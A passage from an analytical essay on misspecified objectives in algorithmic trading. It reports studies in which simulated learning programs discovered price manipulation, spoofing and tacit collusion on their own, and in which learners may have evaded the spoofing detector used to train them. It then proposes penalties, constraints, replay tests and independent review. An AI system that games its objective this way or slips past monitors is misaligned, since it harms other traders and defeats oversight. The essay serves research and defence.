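| Gain from moving the price | 0.00232 | 0.00021 | 0 |
| Cost of temporary impact | 0.00127 | 0.00127 | 0.00127 |
| Expected cash flow | 0.00104 | −0.00106 | −0.00127 |

With linear impact, the expected cash flow of any round trip is (θ/2 − κ) × Σv². Here θ/2 − κ is −0.00025, so every round trip loses money on average and the best plan is not to trade.

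An exponent of 0.1 is a strong assumption. With an exponent of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the best two-speed plan gains only about 0.00006. The model also leaves the price about 0.0012 higher after the round trip, although nothing about the company has changed, and a trader could repeat the scheme indefinitely. Real traders would presumably notice the pattern and sell into it. A program that profits this way in a simulator may have found a flaw in the simulator rather than a way to make money. A reviewer hardly needs to settle which, because the firm shouldn't trade on a profit that is either imaginary or manipulative.

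In this literature, "price manipulation" means any round trip with a positive expected cash flow, whereas a court would also consider what the trader knew and intended.

### Whether a learning program finds the scheme

Tsaknaki and colleagues then trained a reinforcement learning program on the problem for 500 simulated episodes. In the program, one neural network chooses the size of each trade and another estimates the reward that will follow. Its inputs were its inventory, the time and the price, with no information about how impact works. They compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct form of the model but had to estimate δ, θ and κ from simulated orders before computing a plan. The table gives the average cash flow over 1,000 new simulations. For the conventional method, the figure is also averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

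| Volatility per step | Learning program, 500 episodes | Conventional method, 500 orders | Conventional method, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.0168) | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| Middle (0.003) | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| Low (0.002) | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

At high volatility, the learning program's gain was indistinguishable from luck, and even the two-speed plan computed from the true parameters made no statistically significant profit. At middle volatility, the learning program made a small but significant profit, while the conventional method's result with 5,000 orders differed significantly from zero in only 5 per cent of repetitions, about what chance would produce. At low volatility, the conventional method estimated the parameters well enough to earn more than the learning program, but it needed ten times as much data.

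The middle row may be closer to a real market than the high one, because the high figure probably overstates the noise. It comes from Microsoft's daily volatility in April 2018, scaled to the duration of a typical large order, but the model applies it to each of the 21 steps.

A more serious problem is that the reward in this study of reward misspecification was itself misspecified. At each step the program received S_t × v_t − κv_t², but a purchase costs money, so the price term in a real cash flow has the opposite sign. The program was therefore rewarded for buying at any positive price, and the round-trip rule then forced it to sell at the end. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last one. When the researchers reversed the sign, it learned to sell first, and they note that the reward's form explains the direction. Under their formulas, the best plan that buys for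 20 steps and then sells gains about 0.0005, which matches what the program earned. The program did find a profitable manipulative policy, but the experiment is weak evidence that a reward for profit leads a program to manipulate the market.

Mizuta's *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) tested that question more cleanly six years earlier. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidate solutions, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats. Each candidate was a list of 800 decisions to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm scored 10,000 candidates per generation on profit alone, for 1,500 generations, in a simulated market of 900 traders who responded partly to the share's fundamental value and partly to recent price trends.

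Following the winning list, the program bought heavily at the start and pushed up the price. The simulated traders then followed the trend, which kept the price rising with little further buying by the program, and the program sold to them at the higher price. Mizuta had not programmed it to manipulate the market or follow any other strategy. When he ran the search again with prices that didn't respond to the program's trades, as in a backtest, it just bought a share trading below its fundamental value.

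Mizuta ran the full search only once, and every candidate faced the same sequence of random events, so the result doesn't show how often a program would find manipulation or whether the trades would work on another day. It does establish that pursuing profit can be enough to lead a program to manipulate the market. It also suggests that a system trained only on historical prices is unlikely to discover a pump-and-dump, and that the risk begins when a firm trains the system in a simulator where prices react to its trades, or lets it keep learning from live trades.

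### Spoofing assembled from ordinary actions

Spoofing requires orders that wait in the order book, so a program can learn it only if its builders let it place and withdraw such orders. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) goes further by including manipulative actions among the program's choices. Its market is a grid of eight situations, which the trader moves through towards a target level of growth by buying and selling two contracts. One square is blocked because few people are selling, and a spoofing action moves the block out of the trader's way.

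When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most situations. From one square, a spoofing trader reached the target in two steps, while an honest trader needed four. This shows less than the title suggests, because the researchers calculated the best policy for a grid they had fully specified and in which they had chosen to let manipulation be potentially profitable. The study's results on penalties, discussed below, are more useful.

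*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, models a market-making program that can place a small limit order, place a large limit order that expires before the next step, trade at the market price, or do nothing. Each action is harmless alone, but a large buy order followed by a small sell order is spoofing, because the large order makes demand look strong just before the program sells.

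The scheme works because traders react to volume imbalance, which is

ω = (V_bid − V_ask) / (V_bid + V_ask)

where the two volumes are the shares waiting at the best bid and the best ask. In the order book shown earlier, 250 shares wait at the bid and 200 at the ask, so ω is 0.11. An extra buy order for 200 shares raises it to 0.38, above the threshold of one third at which Cartea and colleagues call a book buy-heavy. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, a sell order in Intel had a 13.8 per cent chance of filling within five seconds when the book was balanced and a 23.5 per cent chance when it was buy-heavy.

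The market maker's objective is profit less an inventory penalty, as in the previous section. For every stock they examined, Cartea and colleagues found a range of penalty strengths at which the best strategy included spoofing, and spoofing became more frequent as the penalty weakened. The program risks someone filling the large order and leaving it with unwanted shares, but under a weak penalty those shares reduce the objective less. In some situations a fill even helps, because the program is likely to resell the shares quickly while the book is still tilted. A developer who lowers the penalty to earn more from the spread could therefore cause the program to spoof without changing anything that refers to spoofing.

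These results describe the best strategy in a model, not the behaviour of a program trading on Nasdaq, although a good learning algorithm should approach that strategy. The main version of the model assumes that a large order always creates an imbalance in the order book. The fill rates come from imbalances that were presumably mostly genuine, and traders might learn to discount fake ones.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated a market with 500 traders who had random private valuations, 500 who traded on their estimate of the share's value, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. He wrote a spoofing program by hand and recorded its orders along with everyone else's. He then trained a neural network to distinguish the spoofer's sequences of 20 actions from those of the other traders. The network needed only two facts about each action: whether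 it placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or sell. In tests it produced 36 false positives and missed one case of spoofing.

Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with programs that learned to maximise profit under different restrictions. The table gives average results per day. The detector's score runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means the trading looks like spoofing.

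| Trading program | Profit ($) | Detector score | Result of traders who read the order book ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rule | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Learner that can't cancel orders or leave them waiting | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Learner with all actions | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Same, with a penalty in the reward | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Same, with suspicious actions made less likely | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

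The learner that could use all actions learned to spoof without being instructed to. The table shows its profit with waiting orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, its profit reached $120,997. It occasionally lost very large sums, which Byrd attributes to fake orders that filled by accident.

Byrd concludes that the last two programs made good profits without learning to spoof, which seems too generous. They earned about forty times as much as the honest rule, and the traders who read the order book still lost about fifty times as much against them as against that rule. Byrd used the same detector to train and evaluate the programs, so they may have learned a form of deception that it misses. He says that the method can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises. A second detector, trained separately and not used to train the programs, would have provided a better test.

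### Learning traders that stop competing

A group of programs can also distort a market by failing to compete. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2023), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators who knew something about an asset's value and traded with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. Such speculators earn more as a group if they all trade gently, because heavy trading reveals their information in the price, but each one alone would do better by trading harder than the rest. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate, yet they settled on gentle trading and earned more than competing traders would, an outcome economists call tacit collusion.

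The programs came to collude in two ways. When prices revealed enough about what the others were doing, the programs learned to respond with a period of aggressive trading whenever a price move suggested that one of them had traded too much. This made cheating unprofitable. In noisier markets, they colluded because they shared a learning error. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck gave up on that kind of trade too early, and since all the programs had the same bias, they all became cautious.

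There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over directly to real markets. In the simulations, a few nearly identical programs trade against each other for a very large number of rounds under fixed rules. Real firms use different algorithms, retrain them at different times and face newcomers who would profit from trading more aggressively. The shared learning error also depends on a weakness of simple Q-learning that a better algorithm might not have. But firms that buy similar models and train them on the same market data may be more alike than these differences suggest.

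In related work on spoofing, Cartea and colleagues found that when two market makers' algorithms kept learning while they traded, they learned to coordinate, and one could profit from the false impression the other had created. When both had finished training before trading, whether they coordinated depended on their starting inventories. A firm that tests its system on its own wouldn't see either effect.

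### Penalties, hard constraints and removing the impact

The most obvious remedy is to add a penalty for manipulation to the objective. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of each spoofing action from 1 to 4.53, only honest actions remained optimal. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well, as it was still among the best actions in several situations even with only a 10 per cent chance of moving the block. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) similarly find that a trader who spoofs deliberately and weighs the gain against the expected fine spoofs less as the fine rises.

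Enough profit will outweigh a penalty for spoofing, just as it outweighs a risk limit coded as a penalty. If a developer sets the penalty to the fine the firm expects to pay, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices, the objective still rewards spoofing whenever the expected profit is larger. Byrd's penalty multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the detector's score. The unrestricted learner earned about 150 times as much as the one that couldn't spoof, so on those figures the detector would need a score above 0.99, removing more than 99 per cent of the reward, before honest trading earned more.

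A program can't break a hard constraint, however profitable that would be. Byrd's restricted learner couldn't leave orders waiting or cancel them, and it scored practically zero on the detector. But that constraint is far too broad for a market maker, who has to withdraw quotes when the price moves. A narrower one could block an order to sell while the program has an unusually large buy order waiting, or shortly after it has cancelled one. This would stop the two-step sequence that Cartea and colleagues describe, but not a pump-and-dump, in which every order is genuine and fills. For an execution algorithm, a simple rule could block trades in the opposite direction, since a program with an order to buy 1,000 shares rarely has a good reason to sell any. A strategy that chooses its own positions needs to both buy and sell, and no short rule separates its honest reversals from manipulative ones.

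A tester can check whether the system would still profit without its own price impact. The tester runs the trained system in a simulator where other traders react to it and records its orders, then replays the same orders against the prices that would have occurred if the system hadn't traded, still charging the usual costs. Impact is an expense for an honest trader, so the replay should show a higher profit. For example, the invented fund's gain on its 1,000 shares would rise from about 60 dollars to about 800. The two-speed plan instead goes from a gain of 0.00104 to a loss of 0.00127.

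Whether profit rises or falls between the two runs is more informative than whether any is left, because a strategy that combines a real forecast with some manipulation can be profitable in both. The tester also needs to close all positions at the end, because otherwise a program that has pushed up the mid-price can count the higher value of its own shares as profit.

To detect spoofing, the tester has to reset fill rates as well as the price in the replay, because in the model by Cartea and colleagues, fake orders change how quickly other orders fill but leave the mid-price alone. This creates some false alarms, because an honest market maker who posts a better price attracts real sellers, and the replay removes that income too. The comparison also depends on how accurately the simulator models other traders' reactions. A fall in profit is therefore a reason to read the orders closely, but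 it doesn't prove misconduct.

None of these remedies covers every case, but they miss different ones. Hard constraints make sense for any pattern that someone can define precisely, and the replay can pick up some that nobody thought to define. A penalty is best used in addition to these, since it can steer training away from manipulation but can't guarantee that the system won't manipulate the market.

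### Intent when no person chose the manipulation

US law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Byrd notes that, under CFTC guidance, reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing. A developer who asked only for profit and got a program that spoofs may therefore not have committed this offence. Mizuta cites the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's broader worry that, under US rules, nobody might be responsible for manipulation that a program discovered by itself.

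The gap is probably narrower than that. Other US rules against deceptive trading also cover recklessness. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by its effect, and it includes orders likely to give a misleading signal about supply or demand, whatever the trader intended. Even if no one designed a program to spoof, intent can also arise later if the firm's own test shows that it spoofs and somebody chooses to deploy it anyway.

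Where liability depends on intent, firms have a bad incentive, because one that never looks for manipulation may be in a safer legal position than one that finds it and argues about what it means. The legal risk is considerable, since the CFTC resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them for a record $920 million. Mizuta suggests obliging builders to prevent their systems from manipulating the market, and Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require a set of independent detectors. Under either rule, a regulator could ask what the firm did to prevent manipulation, which is much easier to establish than what anyone intended.

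## The case for writing the objective down as a risk policy

A firm can show what it did to prevent manipulation far more easily if somebody wrote down, before a trading system went live, what the system was for and which ways of making money were off limits. Financial firms already keep documents like this for the risks they take. The proposal is to do the same for a trading system's objective function.

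A risk policy starts from the firm's risk appetite, which is the amount and kinds of loss it will accept in pursuit of its plans. In its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, asks large institutions to put this in writing, with numbers where possible and words for risks that are hard to count, such as misconduct. Managers turn the appetite into limits for each business. The board approves the statement, senior executives are accountable for it, staff report serious breaches upwards, and an independent assessor periodically checks that the arrangement works. A business can get a higher limit if senior management agrees and the firm's total risk stays within its appetite. Firms usually add a review date.

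Under the guidance, the statement should also record the assumptions behind the firm's plans and be linked to how the firm pays people. But the framework does not cover how the firm sets strategy or the models that measure risk, so a board could follow all of the guidance without ever seeing the formula that its trading system maximises.

The case for closing that gap rests on four claims:

1. An optimiser exploits what its objective omits.
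2. Limits cap the size of a loss but don't change what the system seeks.
3. Builders share the blind spots of their formula, and firms often pay them on its results.
4. Automated losses can outrun human correction.

If these hold, a firm should state the objective explicitly and have someone other than the builders approve it before any money is at stake.

### What happens to the things an objective omits

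Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several features of the world and gives a machine an objective that depends on only some of them. All the features share limited resources. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise a feature in the objective.

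Their example is a video site whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Call the amounts a, b, c and d. The designer wants a + b + c + d to be high, but limited resources keep a² + b² + c² + d² at or below 100, and no amount can fall below zero. Suppose all four start at 5, which gives the best possible total of 20. A program that maximizes only a + b will raise those two to about 7.1 each and let the others fall to zero. This raises its score from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the designer's total from 20 to 14.1.

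The loss can be much larger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the machine eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level if the omitted feature can fall far enough and if every state that leaves the person reasonably well off keeps all the features within finite bounds.

An objective that includes everything that matters, at least roughly, can still lead to disaster. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, after reporting that a critic, Neth, faulted the earlier model for ignoring such objectives. In their simplest model, one wrong value is enough. A program controls two railway switches, which it can leave in four positions. It assigns three of them the same values as the operators do, but it assigns the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. The program therefore chooses the crash, even though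 it agrees with the operators on 75 per cent of the positions.

These results describe what an unlimited optimiser could do. Cross and colleagues prove that a disastrous objective can pass a strict test, but not that a typical one would be disastrous. An execution algorithm that compares only five schedules has little room to find a loophole. The simulated programs that learned to pump prices or spoof are more direct evidence for trading. The claim therefore seems sound as a tendency that strengthens as the optimiser searches more, so a reviewer needs to know how many candidates it compared as well as what it scored them on.

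### Whether hard limits are enough

Many risk managers would reply that a firm doesn't need to understand the objective if the limits are tight. The theory partly supports them, because limiting how far an omitted feature can fall also limits the damage. Suppose an execution algorithm may buy at most 1,000 shares of one named stock, and never above 101 dollars a share. If the mid-price is 100.25 dollars, it can overpay by at most 750 dollars, whatever its objective.

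But the same theorem implies that an optimiser will push a quantity the objective omits to its limit and keep it there. If risk managers allow a fund to borrow up to twice its capital, expecting it to do so rarely, and the objective does not penalise borrowing, the fund will probably borrow that much all the time. Managers would then have to set each limit at a level they could accept every day, which is often much stricter than what they would accept in an emergency.

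Limits also constrain only the quantities that someone decided to measure. A program that spoofs with orders of ordinary size can stay within every cap on price, volume and loss, and may never have a losing day. The objection is nearly right for a narrow execution algorithm, where a page of documentation is enough. It is much weaker for a market maker or a strategy that chooses its own positions, because these have many more ways to make money within their limits.

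### Builders' blind spots and the need for secrecy

*In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) against the founder of the money manager AXA Rosenberg, shows how long an error in an objective can last when few people can read the code. According to the SEC, the firm's system used one model to estimate returns, another to estimate risk, and an optimiser to balance the two. In April 2007 two programmers connected a new risk model to the optimiser. Some risk figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the programmers' code did not convert them all to the same scale.

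Suppose a portfolio has a risk of 20 per cent a year from individual companies and an independent risk of 15 per cent a year from their industries. The total variance is 20² + 15², or 625, and industry risk makes up 36 per cent of it. If the industry figure is entered as 0.15 instead of 15, the total becomes 20² + 0.15², or about 400.02, and industry risk has almost no effect on the objective.

An employee found the error in June 2009 while working on the next version. Barr Rosenberg, who had designed the original system and received part of the firm's fee income, told the few people who knew about the error to keep quiet. The group's chief executive didn't learn of it until November. The SEC put the losses at about $217 million across more than 600 client portfolios. Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying the findings.

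Only Rosenberg and a small circle of trusted employees had full access to the code. But a reviewer could probably have found the error without reading it, by doubling the risk of one industry in a test and noticing that the recommended portfolio barely changed.

Pay can make matters worse. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, a model builder at the investment firm Two Sigma, secretly altered at least 14 models so that they copied other models' forecasts while he presented them as original. It alleges that this caused clients at least $165 million of harm, which the firm repaid. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the firm approved the models and that Wu changed their parameters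 after release. It puts his inflated year-end pay at about $23 million.

If the allegations are true, a signed document alone wouldn't have stopped him. Approval has to apply to one exact version of the code and parameters, and the trading software should block any other version from running.

Both cases involve concealment, so they provide little evidence about honest blind spots. The experiment on reward design provides better evidence, because more than half of its participants ended up with a reward that didn't encode the task. But nobody knows a system as well as its builders do, and an unskilled reviewer may well miss more than they would. This is a reason to keep the builders involved and add a second reader with technical skill.

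Firms also object that their strategies are secret. The most valuable secret is usually the signal, meaning which data predict which prices. The objective is often a textbook formula with a few constants, and a firm can show it to two or three employees under the same confidentiality rules as the developers. Secrecy remains a real concern when a very small firm has to hire an outsider or when the reviewer needs to see the code. It justifies a short list of readers, but AXA Rosenberg's list was so short that clients kept losing money for months after somebody found the error.

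### Losses that people correct too late

Automated trading can lose money quickly. In 2012, faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. But speed by itself is a better argument for automatic controls, such as a throttle that can react within milliseconds, than for written documents.

The AXA Rosenberg error lasted more than two years. Clients complained about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, and the firm's staff blamed the market. Rudner and Toner regard slow failures like this as the more worrying kind for people who decide where to use machine learning, because tests often don't reveal them. An automatic switch helps only if someone has specified what should trigger it.

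People often correct automated losses too late, sometimes because the losses happen fast and sometimes because nobody realises that an error caused them. A written objective helps mainly in the second case, when losses build slowly. If the firm has recorded in advance what the system should hold and what its trading should cost, staff can compare the results with that record instead of inventing an explanation afterwards.

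### Large systems and language models

A large trading system may have no single objective to write down. For example, a strategy that maximises risk-adjusted return might send orders to an execution algorithm that minimises cost, while a separate program decides how much capital each strategy gets. At AXA Rosenberg, the error was in the connection between two components, so it might not have shown up in separate documents for each.

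The Financial Stability Board faced a similar problem with risk appetite, and it allows several documents as long as they form a "coherent whole". A firm could do the same by writing one statement for each component and a short one for the complete system. The system statement would give the intended overall result and the values that pass between components, with their units. That answers most of the objection, but somebody still has to test the complete system, because two strategies can each stay within their own statement and together hold far too much of one share.

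A language model's objective is harder to write down in such a document. A fund can record the model's complete prompt, but the prompt is only one influence on its behaviour. Developers engineer several objectives into these models, including accurate prediction of the next piece of text, helpfulness and safety, as Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues note in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The fund then adds its prompt and perhaps further training. *Trade-R1* (2026), which presents a method for training language models to trade, warns that training on realised profit alone can encourage a model to exploit volatility instead of learning to reason well. In a rising market, for example, a model that always buys earns a high reward whatever reasons it gives.

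This objection is largely right. Nobody can approve a language model's aims the way they can approve a formula. The fund can still write down the result it wants, the exact prompt and model version, any training reward, and how the model behaved in tests. Rudner and Toner call a system's actual behaviour its revealed specification, and this is the best evidence available of a language model's aims. The fund then judges the tests against the result it wrote down, and the approval ends when the provider supplies a new model version.

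### When the document becomes a formality

Rudner and Toner give an example of misspecification that involves no machines. Senior managers want employees to understand a topic, so they require yearly training, and the employees sit through it without paying attention. Objective statements could easily fail in the same way. If managers check only that a statement exists, developers will copy the last one and change the name.

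The Financial Stability Board warns supervisors about boards that "rubber stamp" management's proposals. It also observes that boards tend to understand a risk statement better when they have to approve it than when they only receive it. Both points suggest giving the reviewer a real decision. A firm can withhold the connection to the trading venue until the reviewer signs, and require each entry to point to a test result, a block in the code or a named person who accepted the risk. The reviewer can then ask to see the evidence for a few entries.

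These measures make an empty document harder to produce, but this objection still seems the most serious in practice. We lack evidence that objective statements reduce trading losses, and a firm that has one may feel safer than it is. The case for them rests on the low cost of writing a few pages, compared with the losses above, and on the questions people have to answer to write them.

### What goes into an objective statement

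The author first states the intended result in words that a client or director would recognise, then gives the formula in words and symbols, with the value and unit of every constant. This entry should also cover any measure that developers used to tune the system or choose between versions, and how many versions they tried. The FCA found that many firms already describe each algorithm's purpose in an inventory, so for them only the formula and its gaps are new.

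Next, the author lists what the formula leaves out and why. "Too rare to appear in the data" is an acceptable reason if the entry leads to a limit, a test or a decision to accept the risk. Rudner and Toner suggest asking what perverse behaviour an objective could encourage, and the author can answer by describing the worst strategy that would still score well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes rewards that are themselves wrong from training environments that have loopholes. Developers fix a bad reward by changing the formula, and a loophole by repairing the simulator or adding a constraint.

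Forbidden ways of making a profit need to be specific. A programmer can code "no sell order in a share while a buy order for it is open", but not "no market manipulation". Blocking a forbidden action is usually better than penalizing it in the reward. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues explain in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) that designers struggle to foresee at which step a program will take the action that leads to harm, so they may penalize the wrong step.

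The entry on data lists each source, how old its data may be, and who outside the firm could alter it. The author also has to state what the system assumes about other traders, who may change their behaviour in response to it. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that maximises clicks, which may lead editors to write more sensational headlines. In a market, traders might notice that an algorithm buys 200 shares every five minutes and start buying just before it does.

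The remaining entries resemble an ordinary risk policy. They set the limits, name one person as owner and another as approver, specify who can grant an exception and for how long, and list the events that reopen approval. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide some theoretical support for reopening approval. In their model, a person who can revise an incomplete objective at intervals can keep gaining from the machine, while one who never revises it eventually loses.

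The closest existing format is the Reward Report. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper, describes the format, and Gilbert and colleagues later developed it into a template with six sections: system details, the intent behind the optimisation, the people and institutions affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Two parts of the template would improve an objective statement. Designers list the measures they watch but keep out of the reward, such as the share of orders a fund's program cancels, and explain why they leave them out. They also keep a changelog of every update and the reason for it, which Gilbert and colleagues consider the main difference from other machine learning documentation.

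A Reward Report is a running record that designers, users and outsiders can discuss, whereas a trading algorithm needs an objective statement to get permission to trade. The Reward Report template therefore has no entry for an approver or for forbidden ways of scoring well. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate it with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller, but give no example from finance.

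### One execution algorithm, documented badly and well

Suppose the invented fund's developers give its execution algorithm the objective "minimise cost" and define cost as the amount paid above the starting mid-price. Buying 1,000 shares in five steps costs 250 dollars, and buying them all at once costs 380. Buying nothing costs zero, so the best plan under this objective is never to trade.

A more careful developer would count the unbought shares too:

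C = Σ nₖ(pₖ − p₀) + u(p_end − p₀)

Here nₖ is the number of shares bought at price pₖ, p₀ is the mid-price at the start, u is the number of shares still unbought at the deadline, and p_end is the mid-price then. The program minimises E[C] + λVar[C], with λ at 0.001 per dollar. This objective has the same flaw. If the price is as likely to fall as to rise, the unbought shares cost nothing on average and add only variance. For 1,000 shares over four intervals, the variance is 4 × 0.2² × 1,000², or 160,000, which adds 160 points to the score. A charge h of 50 cents for each unbought share corrects the ranking. The table gives each plan's score, and the program picks the plan with the lowest.

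| Objective | Buy in five steps | Buy all at once | Buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount paid above the starting mid-price | 250 | 380 | 0 |
| E[C] + λVar[C] | 298 | 380 | 160 |
| E[C] + λVar[C] + hE[u] | 298 | 380 | 660 |

The completed statement might then look like this.

| Field | Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended result | Minimise cost | Complete the fund's orders on time, at a low and fairly predictable cost, without misleading other traders |
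| Formula | Price paid | Minimise E[C] + λVar[C] + hE[u], with λ = 0.001 per dollar and h = 0.50 dollars per share; best of 12 versions tested |
| Left out, and why | Nothing | Whether the order is wise (the strategy decides); any price trend during the order (too hard to estimate); effects on other holdings (small at this size) |
| Forbidden means | Anything illegal | Selling a share while buying it; placing an order in order to cancel it |
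| Data | Market data | The exchange's order book and the fund's own fills; stop if either is over two seconds old |
| Other traders | No entry | Sellers refill the book within five minutes; nobody trades ahead of the program |
| Limits | Standard limits | 150,000 dollars per parent order; 200 shares per child order; 10 per cent of other traders' recent volume; pause and call the trader if the price moves 2 per cent |
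| Owner | Trading team | The head of execution, by name; the chief risk officer approves, and any exception lasts one day |
| Reopens approval | Annual review | Any change to code, constants, data or venue; average cost over 50 orders above 1.5 times the forecast; any hard block; six months at the latest |

A reviewer can still find fault with the better version. With h at 50 cents, the program will leave shares unbought at the deadline rather than pay more than 50 cents above the mid-price, so it will stop buying when the spread gets very wide. That is reasonable for an ordinary purchase, but for a hedge, like the one behind the 2010 sell program, an unfilled order could cost the fund far more than 50 cents a share. The owner would then need a higher h and a new approval.

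## Independent review and what the rules require

The chief risk officer who approves the fund's objective statement can't tell from the document whether the program minimises the formula in it. Somebody has to check the code, and it should be somebody who neither built the system nor shares in its profits.

### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer's independence depends on who they report to, what determines their pay, how much of the system they can see, and whether they can refuse approval.

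The European Commission's RTS 6 defines independence only for staff who monitor live trading. They must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader when necessary. Before deployment, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm, but RTS 6 doesn't expressly stop a firm from choosing the head of the desk that will profit from it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, or PRA (2018), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms in the UK, goes further in its supervisory statement SS5/18. It expects a competent team that had no part in developing the code to do the testing, and risk managers from outside the trading business to sign off before approval.

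Pay can bias a reviewer even when the reporting line is sound. Suppose a strategy is expected to earn the fund 2 million dollars a year and the reviewer's bonus is 1 per cent of that. Refusing approval would cost the reviewer 20,000 dollars a year, while clients would bear most of the loss if the strategy were approved and later failed. RTS 6 has no rule on this, although the EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay control staff independently of the results of the business they oversee. A developer from another team can be a good reviewer if their bonus doesn't depend on the system, but two teams that always review each other's work may start giving lenient reviews in return for the same treatment.

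Reviewers need to see the code, the constants, the training data, the simulator and the versions that developers rejected. Getting this access is hardest when the firm has bought its algorithm. The FCA found that some firms with third-party algorithms had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed them and relied on the vendor's own simulation tests. The European Commission's RTS 6 makes a firm fully responsible for software it buys and requires it to have enough knowledge and documentation to meet that responsibility. A reviewer who can't see the code can still run test cases through the program and watch what it does, but the firm should then approve the program for a narrower range of uses.

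The rules differ most on the power to refuse. RTS 6 gives risk and compliance staff authority to challenge traders when trading causes disorder or looks like market abuse. That authority mostly comes too late for a review before launch. The PRA expects these staff to be able to restrict algorithmic trading or impose extra limits on it. A chief executive may still overrule a reviewer, but should have to do so in writing.

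An independent reviewer can also be incompetent. In a fund with five employees, the only people who can read the code may be those who wrote it, so the fund could hire an outsider for a few days. Some of the firms in the FCA's review had external auditors examine their yearly self-assessments. These audits often led to recommendations and a list of actions that the firm had to complete.

### Checking the formula against the code

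According to its statement, the fund's execution algorithm minimises E[C] + λVar[C] + hE[u], where u is the number of shares left unbought at the deadline and h is a charge of 50 cents per share.

It is best to read the code before the written statement of the objective, because a reviewer who already has a formula in mind tends to see it in the code. The reviewer starts from the number that the optimiser minimises, traces it back through the code, and writes down every term with its sign and unit. Signs and units deserve the most attention. Because of a wrong sign, Tsaknaki and colleagues' learning program learned to buy at any positive price. At AXA Rosenberg, mixing decimals and percentages nearly removed a whole category of risk from the calculation.

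Suppose the reviewer finds that the code counts unbought shares in lots of 100. The charge for leaving 1,000 shares unbought is then 5 dollars instead of 500.

If a program has learned its policy, the reviewer needs the training code and some proof that the live policy came from it, such as repeating the training run. If a language model makes the decisions, there is no complete formula to derive, so the reviewer has to rely much more on observing what the model does.

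For each part of the intended objective, the reviewer next looks for the term, limit or accepted gap that deals with it. "Complete the fund's orders on time" depends entirely on the charge for unbought shares, and that charge is now a hundredth of its proper size. The developers' tests could easily have missed this. If they compared only schedules that complete the order, u was zero every time, and the stated and coded formulas gave identical scores. The reviewer therefore has to look for outcomes those tests didn't cover.

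### Finding out what wins

Optimising the coded formula with a different method is a good way to reach such outcomes. In this example the reviewer can try every schedule. If the program buys in blocks of 100 shares at five points in time, there are 3,003 possible schedules, of which 1,001 complete the order, and a laptop can score them all in well under a second. The scores below use the same order book and volatility as before, and the lowest score is best.

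| Shares bought at each step | Score under the stated formula | Score under the code |
|---|---|---|
| 400, 200, 200, 200, 0 | 292.4 | 292.4 |
| 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | 298 | 298 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 660 | 165 |
| 200, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 552.4 | 156.4 |

The schedule in the top row scores best under the stated formula. It buys a little faster than the developers' five equal steps, which is fine. The schedule that scores best under the code buys 200 shares and leaves the other 800 unbought.

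The developers' own optimiser might never choose that schedule if it searches only complete ones. But somebody could replace it next year with a better optimiser that lacks this restriction. Similarly, in experiments by Booth and colleagues, rewards that worked with one learning algorithm often failed with another.

Most trading systems have far too many possible strategies for the reviewer to try them all, so the reviewer can search using random sampling, a genetic algorithm like Mizuta's or a different learning algorithm, preferably with more computing time than the developers used. The report should give the number of strategies tried, because finding no loophole among 500 strategies is weak evidence that there isn't one.

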